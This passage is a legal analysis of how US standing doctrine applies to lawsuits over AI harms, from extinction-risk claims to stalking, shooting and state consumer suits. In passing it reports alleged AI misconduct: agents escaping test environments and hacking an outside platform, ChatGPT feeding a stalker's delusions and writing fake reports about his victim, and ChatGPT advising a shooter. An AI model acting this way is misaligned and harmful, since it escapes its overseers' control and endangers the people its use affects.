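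### The particle collider and the end of the Earth

The closest federal precedent for a suit over human extinction is a challenge to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. In 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued several US agencies and CERN, the European physics organization, to stop the collider. They feared that its collisions might turn Earth into a lump of exotic matter called a strangelet, or create a black hole that would swallow Earth or a magnetic monopole that would set off a runaway reaction. The agencies relied on a safety review that found "no basis for any concerns", as the Hawaii court recorded in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008).

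The plaintiffs claimed only that the United States, which had paid $531 million toward construction, should first have prepared an environmental impact statement. The trial judge dismissed the case because the American share, under 10 percent, was too small to require one. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit affirmed on standing instead. It held that even someone who complains of a missing study must face "some credible threat of harm", and that Wagner had at most alleged that the experiments could have "potential adverse consequences". It added that CERN, which ran the collider, was not properly before the court.

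OpenAI or Google would cite *Sancho*, although it is unpublished and does not bind later judges. But the facts differ in a way that helps AI plaintiffs, because CERN's scientists denied any danger, while the heads of the leading AI companies have repeatedly said there is one. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed for four advocacy groups against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, collects such statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. The complaint also alleges past incidents, such as hundreds of AI agents escaping from OpenAI's test environments in July 2026 and hacking an outside platform.

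Defendants' own statements about a risk make it harder to dismiss as fantasy, but they don't make it imminent. Amodei's figure has no date, covers the whole industry, and isn't tied to harm to any particular person. Hunt had quoted similar warnings, and his complaint still failed. The incidents are probably better evidence for a federal plaintiff, but mainly for one who resembles the earlier victims. A company that runs the same kind of platform the agents broke into could argue that there is a substantial risk of another attack, while a retired teacher in Ohio would have more trouble showing a substantial risk of harm.

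The four groups sued in a California state court in November 2026, so Article III does not apply to their case for now. California's Unfair Competition Law has its own injury test, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organization can meet this test with staff time spent responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission. A federal court would be much stricter. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court wrote that an advocacy group "cannot spend its way into standing" by campaigning against what the defendant does.

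### Adding up small risks

An organization can also sue on behalf of its members, and a large membership may turn a tiny individual risk into a likely injury to someone in the group. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged a rule that allowed continued use of methyl bromide, a pesticide that thins the ozone layer. By one estimate, the rule gave each person a lifetime chance of about 1 in 200,000 of getting a nonfatal skin cancer. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., first ruled that this risk was too small. On rehearing, it ruled that the risk was enough because a few of the group's roughly 490,000 members would fall ill.

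The expected number of cancer cases is 490,000 divided by 200,000, or 2.45. If one member's cancer doesn't change another's risk, the chance that no member gets cancer is (1 − 1/200,000)^490,000, or about 8.6%. So although each member's risk is only 1 in 200,000, the chance that at least one member gets cancer is about 91%.

With an AI catastrophe that strikes everyone at once, a larger group is no more likely to include a victim. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an event that kills everyone. The expected number of deaths in a group of 490,000 is 4,900, far more than the two or three skin cancers. But either every member dies or none does, so the chance that the group loses at least one member is still 1%, the same as the chance that any one person dies.

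| Risk to each of 490,000 members | Expected number harmed | Chance that at least one is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200,000, independent | 2.45 | About 91% |
| 1 in 200,000, one event that strikes everyone | 2.45 | 0.0005% |
| 1%, one event that strikes everyone | 4,900 | 1% |

If the disaster would hit only some people, the group's case is hardly better, because the chance that at least one member is hurt by it can never exceed the chance that it happens. Imminence concerns whether an injury is coming, and recruiting more members does not help show that, although a lawyer for the group would no doubt stress the 4,900 expected deaths, and the *NRDC* court did mention how many members would become ill.

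The method suits ordinary product defects better. If a medical chatbot gave dangerous advice to 1 in 100,000 patients, and its errors were independent, a patients' group with 300,000 members who used it could expect three of them to receive such advice, and the chance that at least one did would be about 95%.

An organization whose members each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of harm might lose on standing today, even if it has many members. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to infer from the Sierra Club's 700,000 members that some would visit the forests at issue, and required organizations to identify a member who will be harmed. An organization can easily name a member when everyone faces the same risk, but that member's own chance of harm is still 1 in 100,000. The D.C. Circuit has also become stricter. In 2007 Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge there, wrote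 in a dispute over tire-pressure warnings that both the increase in risk and the resulting total risk must be substantial. Public Citizen, the consumer group that brought that case and is now one of the four plaintiffs in the California suit, lost it on standing the next year.

### Whether a worse harm can be less likely

Jonathan Remy Nash, a law professor at Emory University, has proposed that courts consider how bad a harm would be as well as how likely it is. His *Standing and the Precautionary Principle* (2008) builds on a remark in *Massachusetts v. EPA* about remote but catastrophic risk, and argues for relaxing the usual demand for certainty when a threatened harm is catastrophic and irreversible. In *Standing's Expected Value* (2013), he went further and suggested measuring injury by expected value, the probability of a loss multiplied by its size.

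There is a good case for treating a risk of future harm as a present injury. Insurance companies already treat risks as present costs. Federal agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they weigh the costs of a regulation, so a one-in-a-million chance of death is an expected loss of $13. A person who has lost $3 to a pricing algorithm can sue, so it seems odd that a person facing the larger expected loss cannot.

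The standard objection is that anyone could then sue over any catastrophe. Everyone alive probably faces at least a one-in-a-million chance of dying in a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, so everyone would have standing to sue whoever arguably contributes to either. Judges would have to estimate the probability of human extinction before deciding whether they had jurisdiction. Scalia's worry in *Lujan* that courts would take over the supervision of policy would fully apply.

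Requiring a minimum expected loss would answer part of this objection. Suppose courts set the minimum at $100,000. A plaintiff must show an injury of her own, so only her own death would count, however many others would die with her. If her life is valued at $13 million, she would need to show about a 0.8% chance of death. That would exclude Wagner's fear of strangelets and most other fears, but it might not exclude fear of AI if a judge believed even a small part of what some developers say. Jurisdiction would then depend on the probability that AI will kill the plaintiff, one of the most disputed numbers in the field. No federal court seems likely to adopt the rule soon.

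### Suing over a present harm

*Duke Power* offers a way around the problem of remote risk. In 1957 Congress limited what the nuclear industry would have to pay after an accident, because insurers would cover only a fraction of the possible damage and companies would not build reactors if they faced unlimited liability. In the 1970s the cap was $560 million. People who lived near two planned plants in North and South Carolina argued that the cap was unconstitutional because it would leave victims of a disaster without full compensation.

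In Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group (1978), people living near planned nuclear plants challenged a federal cap on liability for nuclear accidents. Chief Justice Warren Burger based their standing on the plants' normal operation, which would warm two lakes the neighbors used and release small amounts of radiation. The Court did not decide whether fear of an unlikely disaster would have been enough. The trial judge had found that the plants would probably not be built without the cap, so the neighbors could trace the harms of normal operation to the law they were challenging. The Court then upheld the cap on the merits.

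A similar lawsuit could arise over AI. According to Platkin LLP, Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If Congress responded with a liability cap, a family living beside a planned data center could cite the noise and exhaust from its generators as their injury. The family would have to show that the company would not build there without the cap. They could then ask a court to strike down the cap because of its effect on the victims of a catastrophe.

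A plaintiff needs standing for each form of relief she seeks. A neighbor who sues a data center's owner over noise can get an order about the noise, but she can't use that injury to stop the company from training a dangerous model inside the building.

### A threat to a named person

A plaintiff can most easily prove a risk of future harm when someone has already threatened to hurt her. In April 2026, a woman using the name Jane Doe asked a San Francisco judge for emergency protection from her former boyfriend. According to Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), ChatGPT had encouraged his delusions and written dozens of fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues. He also left her threatening voicemails and used the chatbot to encode a death threat. OpenAI had banned him in August 2025 after its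 safety system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, but it restored his access after an appeal and apologized for the inconvenience. When Doe reported him that November, OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but took no action that she could see.

Police arrested him in January 2026 on charges that included communicating bomb threats. On April 8 he won his release because the state had taken too long to move him from jail to a mental health facility. OpenAI suspended his ChatGPT account the same day, and Doe sued the next day. On April 13 Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on May 6 and to give Doe's lawyers his chat logs, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

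Kahn did not have to apply Article III, and California law lets a plaintiff seek an injunction against a threatened harm. But Doe would probably have shown an imminent injury in federal court too. The main obstacle would be *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983). Police had choked Lyons during a traffic stop, but the Supreme Court held that he could not get an injunction against chokeholds because he couldn't show that they were likely to choke him again. Doe had much stronger evidence of future harm, since the same man had threatened her repeatedly, he had just left custody, and OpenAI had already reversed one ban. Hunt, by contrast, could not say who would be hurt or when.

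### Whether Congress could let anyone sue

An AI safety act could include a citizen-suit clause like the one in *Lujan*, but a plaintiff suing under it would still need an injury of her own, and Congress can't make a 1-in-200,000 risk imminent by declaring it so.

The sponsors of recent federal bills have mostly not tried to let people like Hunt sue over a risk of future AI harm. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would make developers submit advanced systems to the Energy Department for testing. It relies on penalties of at least $1 million a day and has no citizen-suit clause. The AI LEAD Act, introduced the same month, would let the federal and state attorneys general sue, as well as individuals, but individuals could sue only if a defective AI system had harmed them.

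A more ambitious bill could draw on cases that plaintiffs have won, such as *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000). The plaintiffs in that case included people who had stopped swimming and fishing in a South Carolina river because a company was discharging mercury into it. The Supreme Court held that they had standing under the Clean Water Act without proving that the mercury had damaged the river, because their reaction was reasonable. In *Clapper*, the Court later distinguished *Laidlaw* because the discharges were undisputed and continuing. The bill could forbid companies to run AI agents that have failed a security test. A bank that took a service offline because such agents kept breaking into similar banks would then have a fairly good claim to standing.

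Congress could also require developers to publish their safety test results and let people who need the results sue to get them. *Akins* supports this, although *TransUnion* suggests that a plaintiff must show what she lost by not having the information. A hospital deciding which model to use on patients could show this more easily than a curious citizen could. Requiring a public safety assessment before each major release would help plaintiffs less than it appears to, since Wagner's suit over the missing collider study failed because he showed no credible threat.

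The boldest option would be for Congress to make dangerous AI releases punishable by a fine and offer informers a percentage as a bounty. The Supreme Court accepts that informers who sue for a share of a penalty have standing. Some judges doubt that such suits respect the President's power over appointments and law enforcement, and a claim for past penalties would not by itself stop the next release. But a bounty would let someone who has not been injured sue an AI company in federal court before a catastrophe.

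## Traceability and redressability: tying the harm to the defendant and to a remedy

A plaintiff with a real injury must still show that the defendant probably caused it (traceability) and that a court order would probably help (redressability). The two usually go together, since ordering a defendant to stop or pay normally helps the person it hurt. Both are harder to prove when someone else's decision comes between the defendant and the harm. This is common with AI, where one company builds a model, another puts it into a product, and a third party decides what to do with the answers.

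### Warth and Allen

Penfield, a suburb of Rochester, New York, adopted a zoning ordinance in 1962 that reserved 98 percent of the town's vacant land for detached single-family houses. In *Warth v. Seldin* (1975), four Black and Puerto Rican residents of the area alleged that the town had written and enforced the ordinance to keep out people with low or moderate incomes. One of them, Ortiz, worked in Penfield but lived 42 miles away.

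Justice Lewis Powell, writing for five justices, assumed that the town had done this and that it was illegal. The plaintiffs still lost because none of them could move to Penfield unless a builder put up housing they could afford. The record mentioned only two proposals for moderately priced housing, and the town had rejected both. Ortiz needed room for a wife and seven children at no more than $120 a month, but one of the projects offered one to three bedrooms. Another plaintiff apparently earned too much to qualify for it. Powell wanted facts showing a "substantial probability" that each plaintiff could have bought or rented in Penfield under different rules. Without such facts, he attributed their inability to live there to the local housing market.

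Justice William Brennan dissented, joined by two others. He argued that the plaintiffs could not know, before questioning witnesses, what builders would have offered if the town had not kept refusing them. The majority, he wrote, "turns the very success of the allegedly unconstitutional scheme into a barrier" to suing over it. Brennan was probably right that it was too early to demand those facts, since judges are supposed to read a complaint generously. Powell did suggest that plaintiffs could win by suing over a particular project. Two years later, in *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.*, a Black factory worker had standing because he wanted to live in a specific development that a Chicago suburb had blocked.

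In *Allen v. Wright* (1984), parents of Black public school children sued the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which is supposed to deny tax exemptions to racially discriminatory private schools. The parents said that its lax standards let many such schools keep their exemptions, which helped white families leave public schools that were being desegregated. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for a majority of five, agreed that losing the chance of a desegregated education is a very serious injury, but she thought the link to the IRS was too weak. It depended on there being enough exempt, discriminatory schools near each family to matter, on schools that lost their exemptions changing their policies or becoming too expensive, and on enough white parents then moving their children to public schools to change the makeup of the classrooms. O'Connor called each of these steps speculative.

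She also relied on separation of powers. If these parents could sue, she reasoned, people could challenge how almost any agency carries out its duties, and judges would become "continuing monitors of the wisdom and soundness" of what the executive does. Justice John Paul Stevens replied in dissent that a tax exemption is a subsidy, and that people buy less of something when it becomes more expensive. He added that separation of powers has no bearing on whether the IRS's conduct affects the schools. He seems right, since a judge's unease about supervising an agency is not evidence about cause and effect. If that unease explains some of the strictness in *Allen*, a suit against an AI company should face a slightly easier test, although the Court has never said so.

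### When other people's choices are predictable

Under the modern rule, a plaintiff can trace a harm to a defendant through other people's decisions if those people are likely to react in predictable ways. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms into suppressing posts about COVID-19 and elections. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six justices, found that the platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts and had started doing so before many of the contacts with officials. A plaintiff had to connect a particular official's pressure to a particular platform's later decision about her own posts. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought one of the five users, a health activist whom Facebook had restricted, had shown that connection.

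Requiring a specific link between the injury and the defendant could make it harder for victims of AI to sue. Suppose a woman finds a fake nude video of herself online, and dozens of programs could have made it. Her injury is clear, but she can't sue the developer of one program without something connecting that program to the video, such as a watermark or the account records of the man who posted it.

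Two weeks before *Murthy*, the Court unanimously dismissed a challenge to the rules for the abortion drug mifepristone. The plaintiffs in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* were doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion, none of whom prescribed the drug. They argued that looser rules would lead to more complications and send more patients to them. Some doctors would then have to take part in an abortion against their consciences, and others would lose time and money. Justice Brett Kavanaugh rejected the conscience argument because federal law already lets doctors refuse to take part. On the lost time and money, he declined to let doctors challenge every relaxed safety rule that might send more patients to emergency rooms. He distinguished speculative links, where nobody can say how others will react, from attenuated links, where the effect is too remote even if predictable.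 If a hospital sued a federal agency for regulating chatbots too lightly, arguing that bad medical advice would send it more patients, it would probably lose because the link is too attenuated.

The associations also sued on their own behalf, but their spending on studies, petitions and public education about the drug could not give them standing. They had relied on *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), in which a fair-housing group sued a company that had falsely told a Black tester it had no apartments. Kavanaugh explained that the false information had interfered with the group's own business of counseling people who needed homes. An AI safety group that spends a million dollars testing a chatbot and warning the public about it is in the associations' position. A tenants' group is much closer to the group in *Havens* if it pays to use the same chatbot and finds that the chatbot gives clients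 the wrong deadlines for contesting an eviction.

Plaintiffs did better in *Diamond Alternative Energy v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025). The agency had let California require automakers to sell more electric cars, and producers of gasoline and other fuels sued. California replied that striking down the rules would not help the producers because drivers now wanted electric cars anyway. Kavanaugh, writing for seven justices, found this argument odd because California was fighting to keep the rules. The state itself had estimated that they would reduce demand for gasoline by more than $10 billion in 2030. The producers could rely on "commonsense economic principles" and the evidence in the record, without testimony from an economist or an automaker about what would happen if the rules were struck down. One extra dollar of revenue would count as redress.

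Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented. She pointed out that the Court had not used common sense to find standing for the tenants in *Warth* or the parents in *Allen*, and warned that it would seem to favor "moneyed interests". A defender of the majority could distinguish Ortiz, who needed one particular home, from a fuel company, which gains from any small change across a market, but that wouldn't explain why the Court also turned away an association of Rochester home builders in *Warth*. The association claimed that the zoning cost its members profits, an economic argument about as simple as the fuel companies'. The Court rejected it because the association had not pointed to a current project that the town was blocking. Jackson was right that the cases are hard to reconcile, though the Court ruled against a business group in *Warth* as well as the tenants.

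AI companies will benefit from *Diamond*. If a state forbids hospitals to use diagnostic software, the developer that sells it can sue, even though the law regulates only the hospitals. A company that rents computers to that developer would have a weaker claim. Skadden's *Supreme Court Rules That Commonsense Economic Principles Can Establish Standing* (2025) notes that the decision leaves open how far removed from the regulation a plaintiff can be and still sue. *Diamond*'s reasoning could also help people who sue AI companies. If an illustrator loses commissions to an image generator, her claim depends on the choices of her former clients, but predicting that some of them will prefer a picture that costs a few cents doesn't require an expert.

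### From the developer to the victim

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. In May 2026, Vandana Joshi, the widow of victim Tiru Chabba, sued OpenAI and Phoenix Ikner, the student accused of the shooting, in a Florida federal court (Agraz, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT in Deadly Florida State University*). Prosecutors believe that ChatGPT advised Ikner on what gun and ammunition to use, and on the time and place that would put the most people at risk (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for bot helping plan a mass shooting*). Joshi accuses OpenAI of failing to build safeguards that would have alerted someone that the police might need to investigate. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers "that could be found broadly across public sources" and had not encouraged anything illegal (The Philadelphia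 Inquirer, 2026).

Joshi's injury is beyond dispute. To trace it to OpenAI, she has to overcome Ikner's own decision to shoot. She could argue that a warning would have led the police to stop him, but that requires OpenAI to have noticed the danger and told somebody, and the police to have acted in time. Her other argument depends less on how others would have acted. According to the complaint, Ikner asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest, and the attack took place near the union just before lunch. If he chose that hour because of the answer, the answer may have contributed to Chabba's death, even if Ikner would otherwise have attacked the campus at another time.

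OpenAI's point that the information was public is an argument about causation, because it implies that Ikner would have found the information elsewhere. That argument might persuade a jury, but at the start of the case a judge has to accept the facts Joshi alleges, and they are probably enough for standing.

Allegations that satisfy traceability may not be enough to win the case. In tort law a plaintiff must prove proximate cause, meaning that the harm was connected closely enough to the defendant's carelessness for the defendant to be fairly held responsible. A deliberate crime by someone else often breaks that connection unless the defendant should have foreseen it. Article III requires less. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that a defendant's act must be "the very last step in the chain of causation", and in 2014 it confirmed that standing does not require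 proximate cause. The federal appeals court in Washington applied this rule to a crime in *Attias v. CareFirst* (2017). Hackers had broken into a health insurer's computers, and the court allowed customers to sue the insurer for its poor security even though thieves would commit any identity fraud that followed.

The two tests differ because traceability screens out plaintiffs who have sued the wrong party, while proximate cause determines who should pay. If Article III required proximate cause, a judge who thought Ikner's crime relieved OpenAI of responsibility would have to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction. OpenAI would then have no ruling in its favor on the merits, and Joshi could start again in state court.

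A deployer often stands between the developer and the victim. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man sued a company whose software screens job applicants, though the employers who used it had made the hiring decisions. He alleged that one rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In 2024 a federal judge in California let part of his case proceed and treated the timing as a sign that no human had read the application. Her ruling concerned discrimination law, not standing, but the same fact would help show traceability. If an employer rejects everyone whom the software scores poorly, the rejection is a predictable result of the score. If a recruiter reads each file and sometimes overrules the score, the applicant needs some evidence that the score contributed to her rejection.

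The causal chain is longest for models that anyone can download. One person may remove the safeguards, another may build the altered model into an app, and a third may use the app to commit fraud. The victim could still try to sue the original developer, but she would need to show that this misuse was likely, perhaps because people had misused the developer's previous model in the same way within days of its release.

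### A separate showing for each remedy

A plaintiff who can sue for damages cannot always get an injunction. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), Adolph Lyons could seek damages for his injuries from a police chokehold, but he could not get an injunction against police chokeholds. Justice Byron White wrote for the majority that, to get the injunction, Lyons would have had to allege both that he would have another encounter with the police and that officers in the city either always choked the people they stopped or had orders to do so.

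Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, noted that chokeholds by the city's police had killed 16 people since 1975. He argued that, under the majority's reasoning, a federal court could not stop a police policy of shooting one suspect in ten, because no one could show in advance that he would be shot. The criticism is fair, because the decision protects a dangerous practice from an injunction when its victims are hard to predict.

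Many people harmed by dangerous AI systems could seek damages but not a court order to change the system. Joshi can seek damages for her husband's death, but a federal judge could not order OpenAI to add the missing safeguards at her request unless she showed that ChatGPT was likely to injure her in the future. Someone who uses a faulty product every day could more easily show this. For example, a diabetic whose insurer makes her use a chatbot that has already given her the wrong insulin dose could probably get an order to fix it. A large damages award may still persuade a company to change its product, but the company would choose what to change.

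### Stopping one company when others carry on

Judge Otake doubted that an order against OpenAI alone would have helped Tamlyn Hunt while its competitors kept operating. The best answer is *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). Massachusetts wanted the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, and said that rising seas were taking its coastline. The agency replied that American cars contributed only a small part of a global problem, and that growth in China and India would cancel out any cut. Justice Stevens, writing for five justices, held that a partial improvement is enough. U.S. transportation produced about 6 percent of the world's carbon dioxide, and reducing those emissions would slow global warming whatever other countries did.

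Chief Justice John Roberts argued in dissent that this made redressability almost meaningless. The case concerned only new American cars, so the emissions at issue were a fraction of that small share. He thought it pure conjecture that regulating those emissions would save any of the Massachusetts coast. He had a good point about the size of the effect, since nobody could have identified any stretch of beach that the rule would save. But if plaintiffs had to show that a remedy would solve the whole problem, no one could sue over a harm with many contributors.

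Whether a plaintiff suing an AI company can use Stevens's reasoning depends on how the companies' risks combine. Suppose five companies each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6 percent. Stopping one company lowers it to 1 − 0.98^4, or about 7.8 percent. Under *Massachusetts v. EPA*, that reduction would probably be enough for redressability, if a court accepted the risk as an imminent injury.

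But the companies affect one another. If one stops, its customers and engineers can move to the other four, which may then go faster. The risk might stay at 9.6 percent, or rise if the rivals are less careful. This happens less, if at all, with carbon dioxide, since a cleaner car in Ohio does not make a Chinese factory dirtier. A plaintiff would therefore need evidence about what competitors would do, and after *Diamond* a company could argue that, as a matter of common sense, they will take its business. She could reduce the problem by suing all the leading developers together, as the four groups did in California in November 2026, but an American court would have trouble enforcing an order against a developer in China.

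None of this matters much when the harm comes from one company's own product. If a chatbot keeps repeating a false claim about a man, a court order requiring the company to stop it helps him even if other chatbots are just as unreliable.

### States as plaintiffs

Stevens also relied on the plaintiff being a state. He wrote that a state deserves "special solicitude" when it sues to protect its territory, partly because it gave up some other ways of protecting it when it joined the Union. Roberts objected that no earlier case had relaxed the test for states, and the Court has since moved toward his view. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), Texas and Louisiana complained that the federal government was arresting too few immigrants whom the law required it to detain, which raised the states' costs for prisons and social services. Eight justices agreed that the states lacked standing. Kavanaugh,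 writing for five of them, warned that almost any federal policy indirectly affects state budgets. Justice Neil Gorsuch, in a concurrence joined by two others, suggested that lower courts leave the idea of special solicitude "on the shelf". Alito, the only dissenter, asked whether the Court had quietly abandoned *Massachusetts v. EPA*.

A week later, in *Biden v. Nebraska*, the Court held that Missouri had standing to challenge the cancellation of student loans because a loan company that the state had created would lose about $44 million a year in fees. A state that sued the federal government for regulating AI too little would need to show a direct loss, such as the cost of repairing a state computer system after an attack by an AI agent. A general rise in police or Medicaid spending would not be enough.

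A state has more ways to establish standing against an AI company than a private plaintiff does. It can seek compensation for its own losses, like any other customer or property owner. It can also sue on behalf of its residents when enough of them are affected. In *Alfred L. Snapp & Son v. Puerto Rico* (1982), Puerto Rico could sue Virginia apple growers for turning away its workers, although fewer than 800 temporary jobs were at stake. A state can also sue to enforce its own laws without having lost anything, because a government has an interest in seeing its laws obeyed, whereas an ordinary citizen with the same interest has only a generalized grievance.

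On June 1, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court, accusing them of putting profits ahead of Floridians' safety. According to Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026), it was the first suit by a state over ChatGPT's allegedly dangerous design. OpenAI would have difficulty moving the case to federal court. A state is not a citizen of any state, so OpenAI could not rely on federal jurisdiction over suits between citizens of different states and would need another ground, such as a claim that depends on federal law. Even in federal court, Florida's interest in enforcing its own statutes would very likely give it standing. The state can therefore ask a judge to change how ChatGPT works without showing, as Joshi would have to, that it faces future harm itself.
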